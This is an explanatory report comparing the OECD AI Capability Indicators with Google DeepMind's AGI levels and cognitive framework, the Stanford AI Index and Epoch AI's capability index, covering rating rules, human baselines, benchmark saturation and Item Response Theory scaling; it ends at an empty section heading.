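# The OECD AI Capability Indicators compared with other measures of AI progress

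## What do the OECD scales measure, and how does the OECD rate AI on them?

The OECD AI Capability Indicators are nine scales that compare artificial intelligence (AI) with human abilities such as language, vision and problem solving. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published them in June 2025. Each scale runs from OECD level 1, for things AI mastered long ago, to OECD level 5, for AI that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. Four other organisations measure AI progress differently. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sorts systems in its Levels of AGI by how many people they outperform. In 2026 it also proposed a cognitive framework that shows where a system ranks among humans on each of ten mental faculties. Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly report that gathers test results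 and other data from across the field. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks AI models' scores on many tests and combines them into one number per model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human.

Much of the evidence behind these efforts comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Comparing a score with human performance requires a human baseline, which is the measured or estimated performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group matters because specialists and the general public will set very different baselines on a chemistry exam. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

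Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive abilities, though the frameworks set the exact threshold differently. The OECD offers level 5 on all nine of its scales as a possible marker of AGI, which is a demanding standard because two of the scales concern robots. It keeps nine separate scores partly because a single average would hide jaggedness, meaning that AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

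### Where the scales come from

The OECD team behind the indicators thought policy makers could learn very little from benchmark scores. OpenAI's o1 model had scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI. In *From PISA to AI*, a blog post that introduced the indicators, the team asked whether this score meant the model was ready for use throughout the economy, and answered that nobody really knew. The OECD has tested 15-year-olds for 25 years through its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), and the team wanted to lay the groundwork for a similar assessment of machines.

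The OECD's scales took five years to develop. According to *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the methods chapter of the OECD's 2025 report, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed them. Another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024, some judging the whole framework and others a single scale in their own field. The core group chose to rate abilities instead of job tasks because most tasks draw on several abilities at once. It also wanted the levels to differ in kind, so a system moves up when it can do something that systems on the level below cannot, but not when it only does the same thing faster or with fewer errors.

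The OECD writes that each scale would ideally be based on formal tests that both AI systems and people had taken. No such tests exist for many abilities, so the experts used whatever evidence they could find and filled the gaps with their own judgement.

The strength of the evidence behind the ratings varies widely between scales. In the OECD chapter that sets out the scales, Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead report that they sampled 120 computer-vision applications from a database of more than 600 and placed each on the vision scale. Half were at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. They also rated 32 component skills, such as detecting motion, using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and the answers of ChatGPT 4o. José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen, who wrote the scale for metacognition (the ability to judge one's own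 reasoning), took three existing benchmarks, estimated how much metacognition each question demanded, and compared that with how AI models had performed. For knowledge and memory, Christian Lebiere reasoned from the design of AI systems about what they could store, retrieve and learn. For creativity, Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi found no comprehensive benchmark and relied on examples. A level 3 in vision therefore has much stronger evidence behind it than a level 3 in creativity, although a table of the ratings doesn't show this difference.

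### The rating rule and the nine ratings

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, the chapter that presents the ratings, says a system must "consistently and reliably" show most aspects of the capability described at a level to earn that level. The experts found a few vision systems with some level 4 abilities, but they judged the performance too unreliable and left vision at level 3. The rule as stated sets no success rate, so a reader cannot tell whether "reliably" means nine successes in ten or 99 in a hundred.

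The OECD words this differently in its methods chapter, where it writes that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level, though any one system may lack some of them. The two versions are consistent only if several systems together cover everything the level describes. The difference could have changed the result for at least one scale, language.

The ratings describe the best AI systems as of November 2024. Several of the ratings are for large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of their own.

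| Scale | OECD level | Systems behind the rating | What the next level would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | LLMs such as GPT-4o | Interpreting context well, handling all modalities, learning continuously |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | Refining work to suit a changing field, as ordinary people do |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs and related generative AI | Learning step by step from the world, noticing gaps in knowledge |
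| Vision | 3 | The best computer-vision systems | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects, improving from feedback |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Reading body language, inferring what people intend |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planning and checking programs | Solving problems described in everyday language |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | LLMs | Evaluating its own knowledge, absorbing unfamiliar information |
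| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories | Working amid moderate clutter with objects of varying shape and weight |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Multi-step tasks and reliable work alongside people |

No single system had this profile. The OECD rates the best AI of any type on each scale, and on five scales the best was not a chatbot: vision, manipulation, robotic intelligence and, less predictably, creativity and problem solving. AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself board games and found strategies that surprised human experts, earned the level 3 rating for creativity. The OECD calls LLMs "typical level 2 systems" on that scale because they depend so heavily on what people have already written.

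The level 2 rating for problem solving is for symbolic AI, meaning programs that apply explicit logical rules to tasks such as planning deliveries. Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen, who wrote that scale, credited LLMs with a level 3 skill for accepting problems in ordinary language, but put them nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. The OECD's experts therefore placed ChatGPT, as it was in late 2024, at level 3 for language and knowledge, level 2 for creativity, social interaction and metacognition, and roughly level 1 for problem solving.

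### Language as a worked example

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro built the language scale from six dimensions. The first three are the language itself (from grammar and meaning to style), the modalities a system handles (text or speech, understanding or producing), and the number of languages it covers. The other three concern its ability to use language to draw on knowledge, reason and learn. For evidence, they sampled half of the roughly 40 task types into which researchers divide the field, such as translation and question answering, and looked at one or more major benchmarks for each.

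Each higher level demands more on all six dimensions. A level 1 program matches keywords in a single language and has no knowledge of the world. At level 2, a system writes grammatical sentences, draws on one body of text and handles two modalities in the most widely documented languages. The three experts put Apple's Siri assistant at the low end of this level. At level 3, a system reliably gets meanings right, draws on many bodies of text, and handles most modalities and a variety of languages. It also shows some logic and social reasoning, and improves through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on selected material). Level 4 adds a proper grasp of context, languages with little written material, and continuous learning. A level 5 system would master tone and humour, think critically with up-to-date knowledge, and learn any language from a small sample.

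GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, did well on world knowledge, number of languages and learning through fine-tuning. According to the OECD, three weaknesses held LLMs back: they could not carry out well-formed analytical reasoning, they tended to hallucinate (state false information as fact), and they could not learn during use. The experts placed LLMs on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 and rounded up because they met most of the level 3 description.

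Under the "all aspects" wording, language would probably have stayed at level 2, because GPT-4o lacked sound reasoning and the OECD names no other system that supplied it. The published descriptions of level 3 also differ. The summary table describes systems at this level as showing "advanced" logical and social reasoning, while the full scale requires only "some forms of" it, which GPT-4o satisfies much more easily. The complaint about dynamic learning also seems out of place in a decision about level 3, since continuous learning first appears in the description of level 4. These problems don't make the rating wrong, but a different panel could have read the same text and evidence and chosen level 2.

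### Weaknesses the OECD admits

All nine ratings fall at 2 or 3, and the OECD says this is an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. The experts wrote each scale as a progression from past achievements to a hypothetical future in which AI can do everything people can. They put what AI could already do at the bottom and what it couldn't yet do at the top, so the AI of the time was bound to land near the middle. If the same group had built scales this way in 2015, the AI of that year would probably have scored 2s and 3s too.

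The steps between levels are not a fixed size, either within a scale or between scales, so a level 3 does not mean that AI has come three fifths of the way to human ability. The written descriptions are more informative than the numbers. The numbers become useful mainly once the OECD rates later systems against the same descriptions and some of the ratings change.

The OECD scales place progress on hallucination at different levels. AI overcomes hallucination at level 5 on the knowledge scale, and critical thinking also appears at level 5 on the language scale, but on the metacognition scale a system already evaluates its own knowledge critically at level 3. The OECD attributes this to its experts' differing views on how hard the problem is to fix, and says later versions may need to harmonise the scales. For now, the same improvement in a model could raise its level on one scale but not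 on the others.

The scales also differ in which humans they compare AI with. The OECD acknowledges that some use an average person and others an expert, and it lists clearer human baselines among its next steps. Level 5 in vision is ordinary human sight, while level 5 in creativity is the work of world-class creators, such as an internationally bestselling book. The creativity of the general population is at level 4. If level 5 on every scale is the marker for AGI, then AI must match ordinary people on some scales and exceptional people on others.

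The language scale has another difficulty, which its authors acknowledge. Researchers make their shared tests harder as AI improves, and this may change which level a given test corresponds to. The OECD argues that its framework will stay stable as AI advances because human abilities are relatively fixed. The descriptions of the levels may stay stable, but the tests used to match AI systems to them will keep changing.

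### What has followed since 2025

The OECD published the scales as a beta version and planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, but it appears not to have issued one. As of early December 2026, the only ratings are those of November 2024. The project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured a new measure of occupations in June 2026 but no new ratings.

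These two years matter because the ratings predate nearly all "reasoning" models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The experts looked at an early preview of o1 and found it still too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. They left its successor o3, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and the AI agents of 2025 to the next edition.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), draws on evidence up to October 2025 but repeats the late-2024 ratings. One of its scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, gives the same nine scores and a change of about zero "from 2025". Hobbs and colleagues label these scores hypothetical, so they are not a new rating of 2025 systems. Their own evidence suggests that at least one rating is out of date. They report that AI systems performed at gold-medal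 level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Forbus and Kyllonen had described level 3 in problem solving partly as solving mathematical and scientific problems put in everyday terms, like the word problems on standardised tests, and AI very likely now meets that part of the description. The rest of the description concerns social and ethical reasoning, which the olympiad does not test.

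In November 2025 the OECD released a technical report on its methods. It contains a draft tenth indicator, for consciousness, which the OECD had left out of the beta release. *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025), a summary for a European Commission website, lists creativity among the areas where AI lags, even though the OECD gave creativity one of its four highest ratings. The most likely explanation for this mismatch is that AlphaZero's level 3 rating is a poor guide to what generative AI can do.

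The most practical use of the scales so far is *The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in May 2026. It compares the abilities an occupation requires with the abilities AI has, and expresses AI's shortfall as an AI Capability Gap index. Occupations with smaller gaps are more exposed to AI.

The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*, a chapter of the 2025 report, had outlined the method using teachers as the example. The OECD tentatively estimates that adapting lessons to pupils with different needs requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI's November 2024 ratings are two levels lower in language, three in social interaction and two in problem solving.

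The finished measure covers roughly 900 occupations. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that office and administrative support has the smallest gap of any major group, at 0.8, with billing clerks and data entry keyers at or near zero. The gap is 2.0 for production work, 2.6 for sales, and 5.8 for both legal occupations and teaching. Community and social services have the widest gap, at 6.4. The index seems to add up shortfalls across the scales, since AI at level 2 or 3 can trail by at most three levels on any one scale. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the OECD does not intend the figures as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and how organisations adopt the technology.

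The abstract of *The OECD AI exposure measure* refers to "current AI systems" but gives no date for the ratings it relies on. Since the OECD has published only one set, "current" most likely means November 2024. Wealth Professional reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rise by one level, exposure spreads from clerical work to computing and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. If AI has gained that level since 2024, the published figures understate how exposed those occupations already are.

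## How do Google DeepMind's levels differ from the OECD's?

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI also end at level 5, but they rank a system's performance against that of people, whereas the OECD's levels describe how much of a human ability AI can reproduce. A program that beats every human at its one task can therefore still be in the middle of an OECD scale. AlphaZero, the board-game program behind the OECD's creativity rating, is an example.

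### Performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) compares nine existing definitions of AGI and sets out six principles for a better one. Most of the scheme follows from three of them. First, a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works inside. Second, it should cover both performance (how well the system does a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). Third, it should include mental tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but should not require physical ones, so a system with no body could count as AGI.

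DeepMind's scheme is a grid, with performance on one axis and generality on the other. Performance has six levels. Level 0 is software without AI, and level 1 ("Emerging") is roughly the performance of an unskilled person. Level 2 ("Competent") starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, meaning the system does at least as well as half of them. Level 3 ("Expert") starts at the 90th percentile and level 4 ("Virtuoso") at the 99th. A system at level 5 ("Superhuman") outperforms all humans. Generality has two values, narrow and general.

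Narrow systems appear at every level of DeepMind's grid, including the highest. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat world champions at chess and Go, are Virtuoso Narrow AI. AlphaZero is Superhuman Narrow AI, and so is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's leading scientists can. General systems reach only DeepMind level 1, "Emerging AGI", where Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023, such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. They said such a system may perform at level 2 or even 3 on some tasks, but its overall level depends on how it does across most of them.

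Morris and colleagues proposed no test for assigning the levels. They left open which tasks should count, whether some should be compulsory, and what share a system must pass. They expected that share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too, and they declined to set a figure such as 90%. Ruling a system out is easier than ruling it in, because one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

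Without a test, the ratings are expert judgements, as many of the OECD's are. The rating of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, shows how loose such a judgement can be. Morris and colleagues estimated that it was Expert Narrow AI because its pictures were better than most people can draw. They didn't rate it Virtuoso because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. But the Expert threshold refers to skilled adults, and DALL-E 2 might well have rated lower against trained illustrators. Morris and colleagues also thought that it might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts that brought out its best work.

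The paper has gone through several revisions, the latest in September 2025, but DeepMind itself appears not to have published ratings of newer systems. Others have since applied the scheme. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates the systems of about 2024 as only Emerging AGI. Gabriel works at DeepMind, though the paper is not a DeepMind rating exercise. The most recent account, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026), compares rival definitions of AGI. It still places the leading language models at Emerging AGI and no public system at Competent AGI, the level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI.

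The rating for late 2024 and the newest available rating are the same, but this is only weak evidence that AI has not advanced. Neither paper tested any models to arrive at the rating, and Aguilera Briones used sources from 2024 and 2025. Systems of late 2026 may have reached Competent AGI, but nobody can determine whether they have until there is an agreed set of tasks.

### AlphaZero on both scales

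AlphaZero is at DeepMind level 5 (narrow) and at OECD level 3 for creativity. The two ratings don't conflict, because Morris and colleagues compared it with human players of the games it plays, none of whom can beat it, while the OECD's experts compared it with everything that people do when they are creative. The OECD describes level 4 as the creativity of the general population, and one of its examples is a wedding speech that links events in the couple's lives in a way that is funny, personal and appropriate. AlphaZero can't write one, and getting better at chess wouldn't bring it any closer to doing so. The OECD's level 5 would also require it to decide for itself what to create and why.

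Planning programs show the same gap more clearly. The OECD describes them as superhuman in narrow domains such as logistics, but gives them level 2 for problem solving. If "superhuman" is meant literally, they would be Superhuman Narrow AI in DeepMind's scheme. A program that already routes lorries better than any dispatcher would not move up the OECD scale by routing them even better. To reach level 3, it would have to turn a problem described in everyday language into a formal model, or work out what the people involved are thinking.

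The OECD designed its scales expecting AI at the bottom levels to be "quantitatively superhuman" in many cases, which means faster or more accurate than people at things people can also do. DeepMind's levels depend mostly on speed and accuracy. The OECD team could therefore conclude in *From PISA to AI* that AI was well behind humans on every scale, even though some of its top-rated systems had already beaten all human competition at their own tasks.

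However, the OECD did not apply its own approach strictly to AlphaZero. The level 3 description for creativity includes generalising skills to new tasks and combining ideas from different domains. Its examples include winning a game with an unexpected strategy, arguing a point successfully in a political debate, and composing an installation of visual art and music. AlphaZero does the first but cannot attempt the other two. A rating based only on how much of human creativity a system covers would have placed AlphaZero lower.

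The top levels differ for the same reason. OECD level 5 generally means that AI matches human ability, while DeepMind level 5 means that it outperforms all humans. A hypothetical machine that sees, remembers and reasons exactly as well as a typical skilled adult would be at OECD level 5 for vision, where the standard is ordinary human sight. In DeepMind's scheme it would be Competent AGI, three levels below the top.

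The OECD's scales do not yet cover abilities that people lack altogether, though a future extension might. Morris and colleagues already include such abilities in DeepMind's level 5, where a general system would be an "artificial superintelligence". They suggest that it might, for example, decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals.

The schemes also rate different things. Each OECD rating can rest on a different system, so nine separate systems could in principle account for nine level 5 ratings. Morris and colleagues rate one system at a time, and nine systems that each excelled in only one area would all count as narrow AI in their grid.

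### Is generality all or nothing?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the grid's other axis, arguing that generality comes in degrees and that sorting systems into narrow and general isn't enough. This matters for regulation because a system that works in many domains can cause trouble in many sectors at once, while the effects of a narrow system tend to stay in its own field.

They propose six steps instead, from G.0 (no ability in any domain) to G.5 (all human cognitive tasks). AlphaGo is at G.1 because it can play only Go. Waymo's self-driving car is at G.2 because it can do a family of closely related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Anthropic's later, more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3, which covers several domains that use different mental abilities. G.4 would require ability in most human cognitive domains.

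The criticism is right about the grid, though Morris and colleagues knew that breadth is a matter of proportion. They discuss at some length what share of tasks a general system should pass, but the grid has no place to record that share. The finer scale helps most with specialist systems, since it separates a Go program from a self-driving car. It helps less with chatbots, because two models that differ considerably in ability can receive the same score.

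### The OECD's objection

The OECD criticised DeepMind's top level in the methods chapter of its 2025 report. It argued that definitions of superhuman AGI, such as DeepMind's, rest on descriptions of human ability that are "abstract and difficult to measure in practice". The OECD reads DeepMind's definition as requiring AI to outperform all humans "across all tasks", which is a little stronger than the wide range of tasks that Morris and colleagues specified.

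The objection is still reasonable. World rankings identify the strongest chess players, so matches against them can show whether a program plays better than any human. No such ranking exists for comforting a friend or planning a school timetable, and testing a sample of people, however large, cannot show that nobody outside it would do better than the machine.

But the OECD's upper levels have a similar weakness. No one has a test for producing "entirely new aesthetics", for example, which is part of level 5 in creativity. The advantage of the OECD scales is that a policy maker can see from a level's description what AI at that level could do, without interpreting a test result. A percentile would be more exact if someone collected the data, but it doesn't describe what the AI can do.

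### DeepMind's plan for measuring AGI

In March 2026 DeepMind published a plan for collecting such data, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Three of its authors also helped create the original levels. The paper divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing outputs such as text, speech and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions (planning, holding back impulses, and switching between ways of thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

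An evaluation would have three stages. First, the AI system takes a broad set of tests for each faculty. The test questions should be kept private so that the system can't have been trained on the answers. The tests should also vary in format and difficulty, and include tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. An independent third party should check the tests and the results.

Next, a large sample of people takes the same tests with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties. These results form the system's cognitive profile.

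This human baseline is easier to beat than the 2023 paper's baseline of skilled adults. A system could comfortably outscore the median adult with a high-school diploma on a test of legal knowledge yet still know far less law than the median lawyer. The 50th percentile in a cognitive profile is therefore a lower standard than DeepMind level 2, at least for specialised skills.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate three kinds of profile with hypothetical systems. The first system falls below the human median on some faculties and would probably struggle with parts of ordinary life or work. The second is above the median on all ten faculties, and the third scores at the 99th percentile on every one. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but pointed out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They add that even a system at the 99th percentile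 on every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. With that caveat they come close to accepting the OECD's criticism, though they don't mention it here.

The OECD makes reliability a condition of its ratings, but Burnell and colleagues do not. They note that a generative AI system can give very different results when it repeats a task, particularly a long one, and they want every score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty. An erratic system would get a lower average and a wider margin of error, but it could still reach a high percentile.

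Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and people use the whole product. But a system with web search can look up the answer to a history question, and the test then no longer measures memory. They leave this problem to each test's designers.

DeepMind builds some of the systems it proposes to rate. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition of AGI is less suitable as a public standard if its author would profit from a particular verdict, though this doesn't make the definition false. Third-party checks would address part of this concern, but DeepMind would still have chosen the faculties and the baseline.

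### Nine domains and ten faculties

The OECD's domains and DeepMind's faculties cover many of the same abilities but group them differently. Metacognition is one of the closest matches between the two. José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the OECD's metacognition scale, also gave feedback on DeepMind's framework.

| OECD domain | Nearest DeepMind faculty | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Perception, generation, learning, memory | DeepMind has no single faculty for language |
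| Social interaction | Social cognition | The OECD includes having a body and a lasting identity |
| Problem solving | Problem solving, reasoning | DeepMind separates drawing valid conclusions from solving problems in a particular field |
| Creativity | None | DeepMind tests some of the processes behind it |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Metacognition | The OECD adds critical thinking |
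| Knowledge, learning and memory | Learning, memory | One OECD scale, two DeepMind faculties |
| Vision | Perception | DeepMind adds hearing and the direct reading of text |
| Manipulation | Generation | Motor control is one entry among many |
| Robotic intelligence | Generation, executive functions | DeepMind has no separate faculty for robots |
| None | Attention | No OECD scale |
| None | Executive functions | No OECD scale, though planning comes under OECD problem solving |

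Burnell and colleagues left out creativity partly because a common definition requires creative work to be both new and good, and judgements of quality are subjective and vary by field. They also suggest that novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They would instead test abilities that contribute to creativity, such as producing a wide variety of ideas, which they class under executive functions. The OECD has little evidence for its own creativity rating, which supports Burnell and colleagues' caution.

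Robotics makes a bigger difference to the overall verdict. Two of the OECD's nine scales cover physical work, while DeepMind's framework lists control of a body or robotic limbs as one item under generation, next to typing and moving a mouse. A system could do poorly on that item and still have a good average for generation, depending on how evaluators combine the scores. AI that did all office work as well as people but couldn't clear a table would look much closer to AGI on DeepMind's list than on the OECD's.

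Burnell and colleagues present their ten faculties as a hypothesis. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty to fail at some tasks most people can do, but say researchers have not yet shown how each faculty relates to performance in real work. The OECD started from the abilities that jobs require, so its list is easier to apply to occupations but harder to turn into separate tests.

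### Real results so far

DeepMind appears not to have published a cognitive profile of any real system as of early December 2026. Many of the necessary tests did not exist when the framework came out. In the blog post announcing it, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outside researchers to compete to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The competition ran from 17 March to 16 April on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, with $200,000 in prizes and results due on 1 June.

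Entrants could try their tests on a selection of leading AI models, so the competition may have produced some scores. To turn those scores into a profile, someone would still have to give the tests to a representative sample of adults and add tests for the other five faculties.

Google has since released a set of 544 prompts to measure how reliable LLMs are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) announced it in November 2026, along with another Kaggle competition. Reliability is central to the OECD's rating rule, but DeepMind's levels set no threshold for it. The results could therefore help with an OECD rating, though they don't show where a model ranks among people on the ten faculties.

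## What do the Stanford AI Index and Epoch AI show that the OECD scales do not?

The OECD has not updated its ratings since November 2024, and there is still no test for assigning DeepMind's levels. Benchmark scores are the main record of what has changed since then. The Stanford AI Index reports them test by test, while Epoch AI also combines them into a single number for each model.

### Stanford's yearly compilation

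Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index. For the technical chapter of the ninth edition, the *AI Index Report 2026*, HAI collected scores from public leaderboards, data repositories and company announcements. HAI assumes that the companies' figures are accurate, though the chapter mentions cases in which outside testers got lower scores than the developer had reported.

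One Stanford HAI chart compares AI with people on 11 benchmarks by dividing the year's best AI score on each by the human baseline, so 100% means that AI equals the baseline. AI has matched or passed people on several older tests, including ImageNet (recognising objects in photographs), SuperGLUE (understanding English) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects). By the end of 2025 it had also reached or come close to the baseline in graduate-level science, college-level questions with images, and competition mathematics. It was still below the baseline on two tests of practical computer work, SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) and OSWorld (using ordinary desktop programs). On SWE-bench Verified, AI rose from about 60% of the baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025.

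The chapter also gives raw scores and human baselines for individual tests:

| Benchmark | Task | Best AI score | Human baseline | Who set the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 93.0% | 81.2% | Experts |
| LongBench v2 | Questions about very long texts | 57.7% | 53.7% | Experts with a 15-minute limit |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 88.2% | 88.6% | The best human expert |
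| WebArena | Tasks on websites | 74.3% | 78.2% | No group named |
| OSWorld | Tasks in desktop programs | 66.3% | 72.4% | Computer science students |
| Video-MMMU | Learning from educational videos | 66.0% | 74.4% | No group named |
| GAIA | Research questions for an assistant | 74.5% | 92.0% | No group named |
| ClockBench | Reading analogue clocks | 50.6% | 90.1% | No group named |

These baselines set very different standards. An AI agent that equalled the students on OSWorld would still fail more than a quarter of the tasks, so it would not be reliable in the OECD's sense. The Video-MMMU result may understate AI's ability, because the leaderboard consists largely of older and smaller models and omits most of the leading ones from late 2025.

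The scores for late 2024 were mixed. OpenAI's o3, which the OECD left to its next edition, had just become the first model to beat the experts on GPQA Diamond, with 87.7%. But AI agents could complete only about 12% of the OSWorld tasks. They solved 15% of the professional-level hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, and 93% by early 2026.

### Two OECD ratings against newer scores

The OECD gave symbolic programs level 2 for problem solving and put LLMs nearer level 1. Researchers compared LLMs with LAMA, a symbolic planner of the kind the OECD credited, on PlanBench, a set of planning problems such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The results for the eight types of problem that Stanford HAI charts add up to 204 of 360 solved by LAMA and 205 by OpenAI's GPT-5.

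By mid-2025, an LLM had caught up with a standard symbolic planner on this test. GPT-5's score fell to 152 when the researchers scrambled the descriptions to disguise what each problem was about, so part of its success depended on familiar wording. The result also doesn't establish OECD level 3, because the problems came in a structured format rather than everyday language. But it suggests that the OECD's low placing of LLMs is out of date.

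For robots, the newer scores fit the OECD's low ratings better. The best method completed 89.4% of the tasks in RLBench, which involve short manipulations in a controlled simulation. In BEHAVIOR-1K, which involves longer household chores, the winning team fully completed only 12.4%. These chores were also simulated, although Stanford HAI calls them "real household tasks" in its chapter highlights. Success in real homes could well be lower.

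### Does the Index ignore human abilities?

In its 2025 methods chapter, the OECD criticised the AI Index for discussing capabilities "without any comparison to human abilities". Taken literally, this is wrong about the 2026 edition, which has a chart of such comparisons. The OECD was writing about the 2025 edition, but that edition probably had such comparisons too, because Stanford HAI introduces the 2026 chart by describing what has changed "since last year's report".

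The criticism is fairer if it means that the Index never turns scores into a judgement about human abilities. Most of the benchmarks in the technical chapter have no human baseline. The best model scored 77.1% on a test of tax questions, but a reader can't tell whether a tax adviser would have scored 60% or 95%. Even where a baseline exists, it covers only the questions on the test. A model that beats experts on GPQA Diamond is better than they are at answering hard science questions, but it may not be able to run a laboratory. The OECD's experts judged what test results imply about language or problem solving in general, while the Index leaves that to its readers.

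The OECD also warned that AI progress can quickly overtake frameworks built on benchmarks with no human baseline. The Index supports this warning. More than a year after o1's release, its MMLU-Pro score, which the OECD had found uninformative, was still the third-best on the leaderboard, and barely four points separated the top 15 models. Models had improved a great deal in the meantime, but their scores on this test hardly reflected it.

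A human baseline doesn't prevent saturation, though. MMLU has one, and Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) describes how models saturated it anyway. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating.

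Other tests may have worse errors. Stanford HAI reports an invalid-question rate of 42% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the axis label on its chart, "Precision@50", suggests that this is the rate among the 50 questions a screening method found most suspicious, not in the whole test.

### How Epoch puts many tests on one scale

When AI models score near the maximum on a test, researchers write a harder one, but a score of 40% on the new test can't be compared directly with 90% on the old. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to make such scores comparable. Epoch also runs an online hub of AI models' results on many benchmarks and reviews the benchmarks themselves. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that of eight recently reviewed benchmarks, one passed, three were flawed, and four had too little published information for a verdict.

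The ECI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It borrows a method from educational testing called Item Response Theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. Epoch AI relates them with this formula:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b [C_m - D_b]}}$$

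A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises with capability. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

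Nobody knows the models' capabilities or the tests' difficulties in advance, so Epoch has to estimate them together. To see how this can work, suppose there are three models and two tests, both tests have a slope of 0.1, and model A's score is fixed at 130.

1. A scores 50% on the first test, so that test has a difficulty of 130.
2. B scores 88% on the first test. By the formula, this puts B about 20 points above the test's difficulty, at 150.
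3. B scores only 27% on the second test, so that test is about 10 points above B, at 160.
4. C takes only the second test and scores 73%, which puts C at 170.

| Model | First test (difficulty 130) | Second test (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
| A (130) | 50% | 5%, predicted |
| B (150) | 88% | 27% |
| C (170) | 98%, predicted | 73% |

A and C never took the same test, but their scores are comparable because B took both tests. The scale also still works after a test saturates. A fourth model at 180 would score 99% on the first test, almost the same as C, but 88% on the second, where C scores 73%. A new test can extend the scale upwards as long as some models get informative scores on both it and an older test.

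Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding the values that best fit the full set of scores. It gives each model a range as well as a central estimate. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end are weak evidence of how able a model is. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

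### The leaders and the pace

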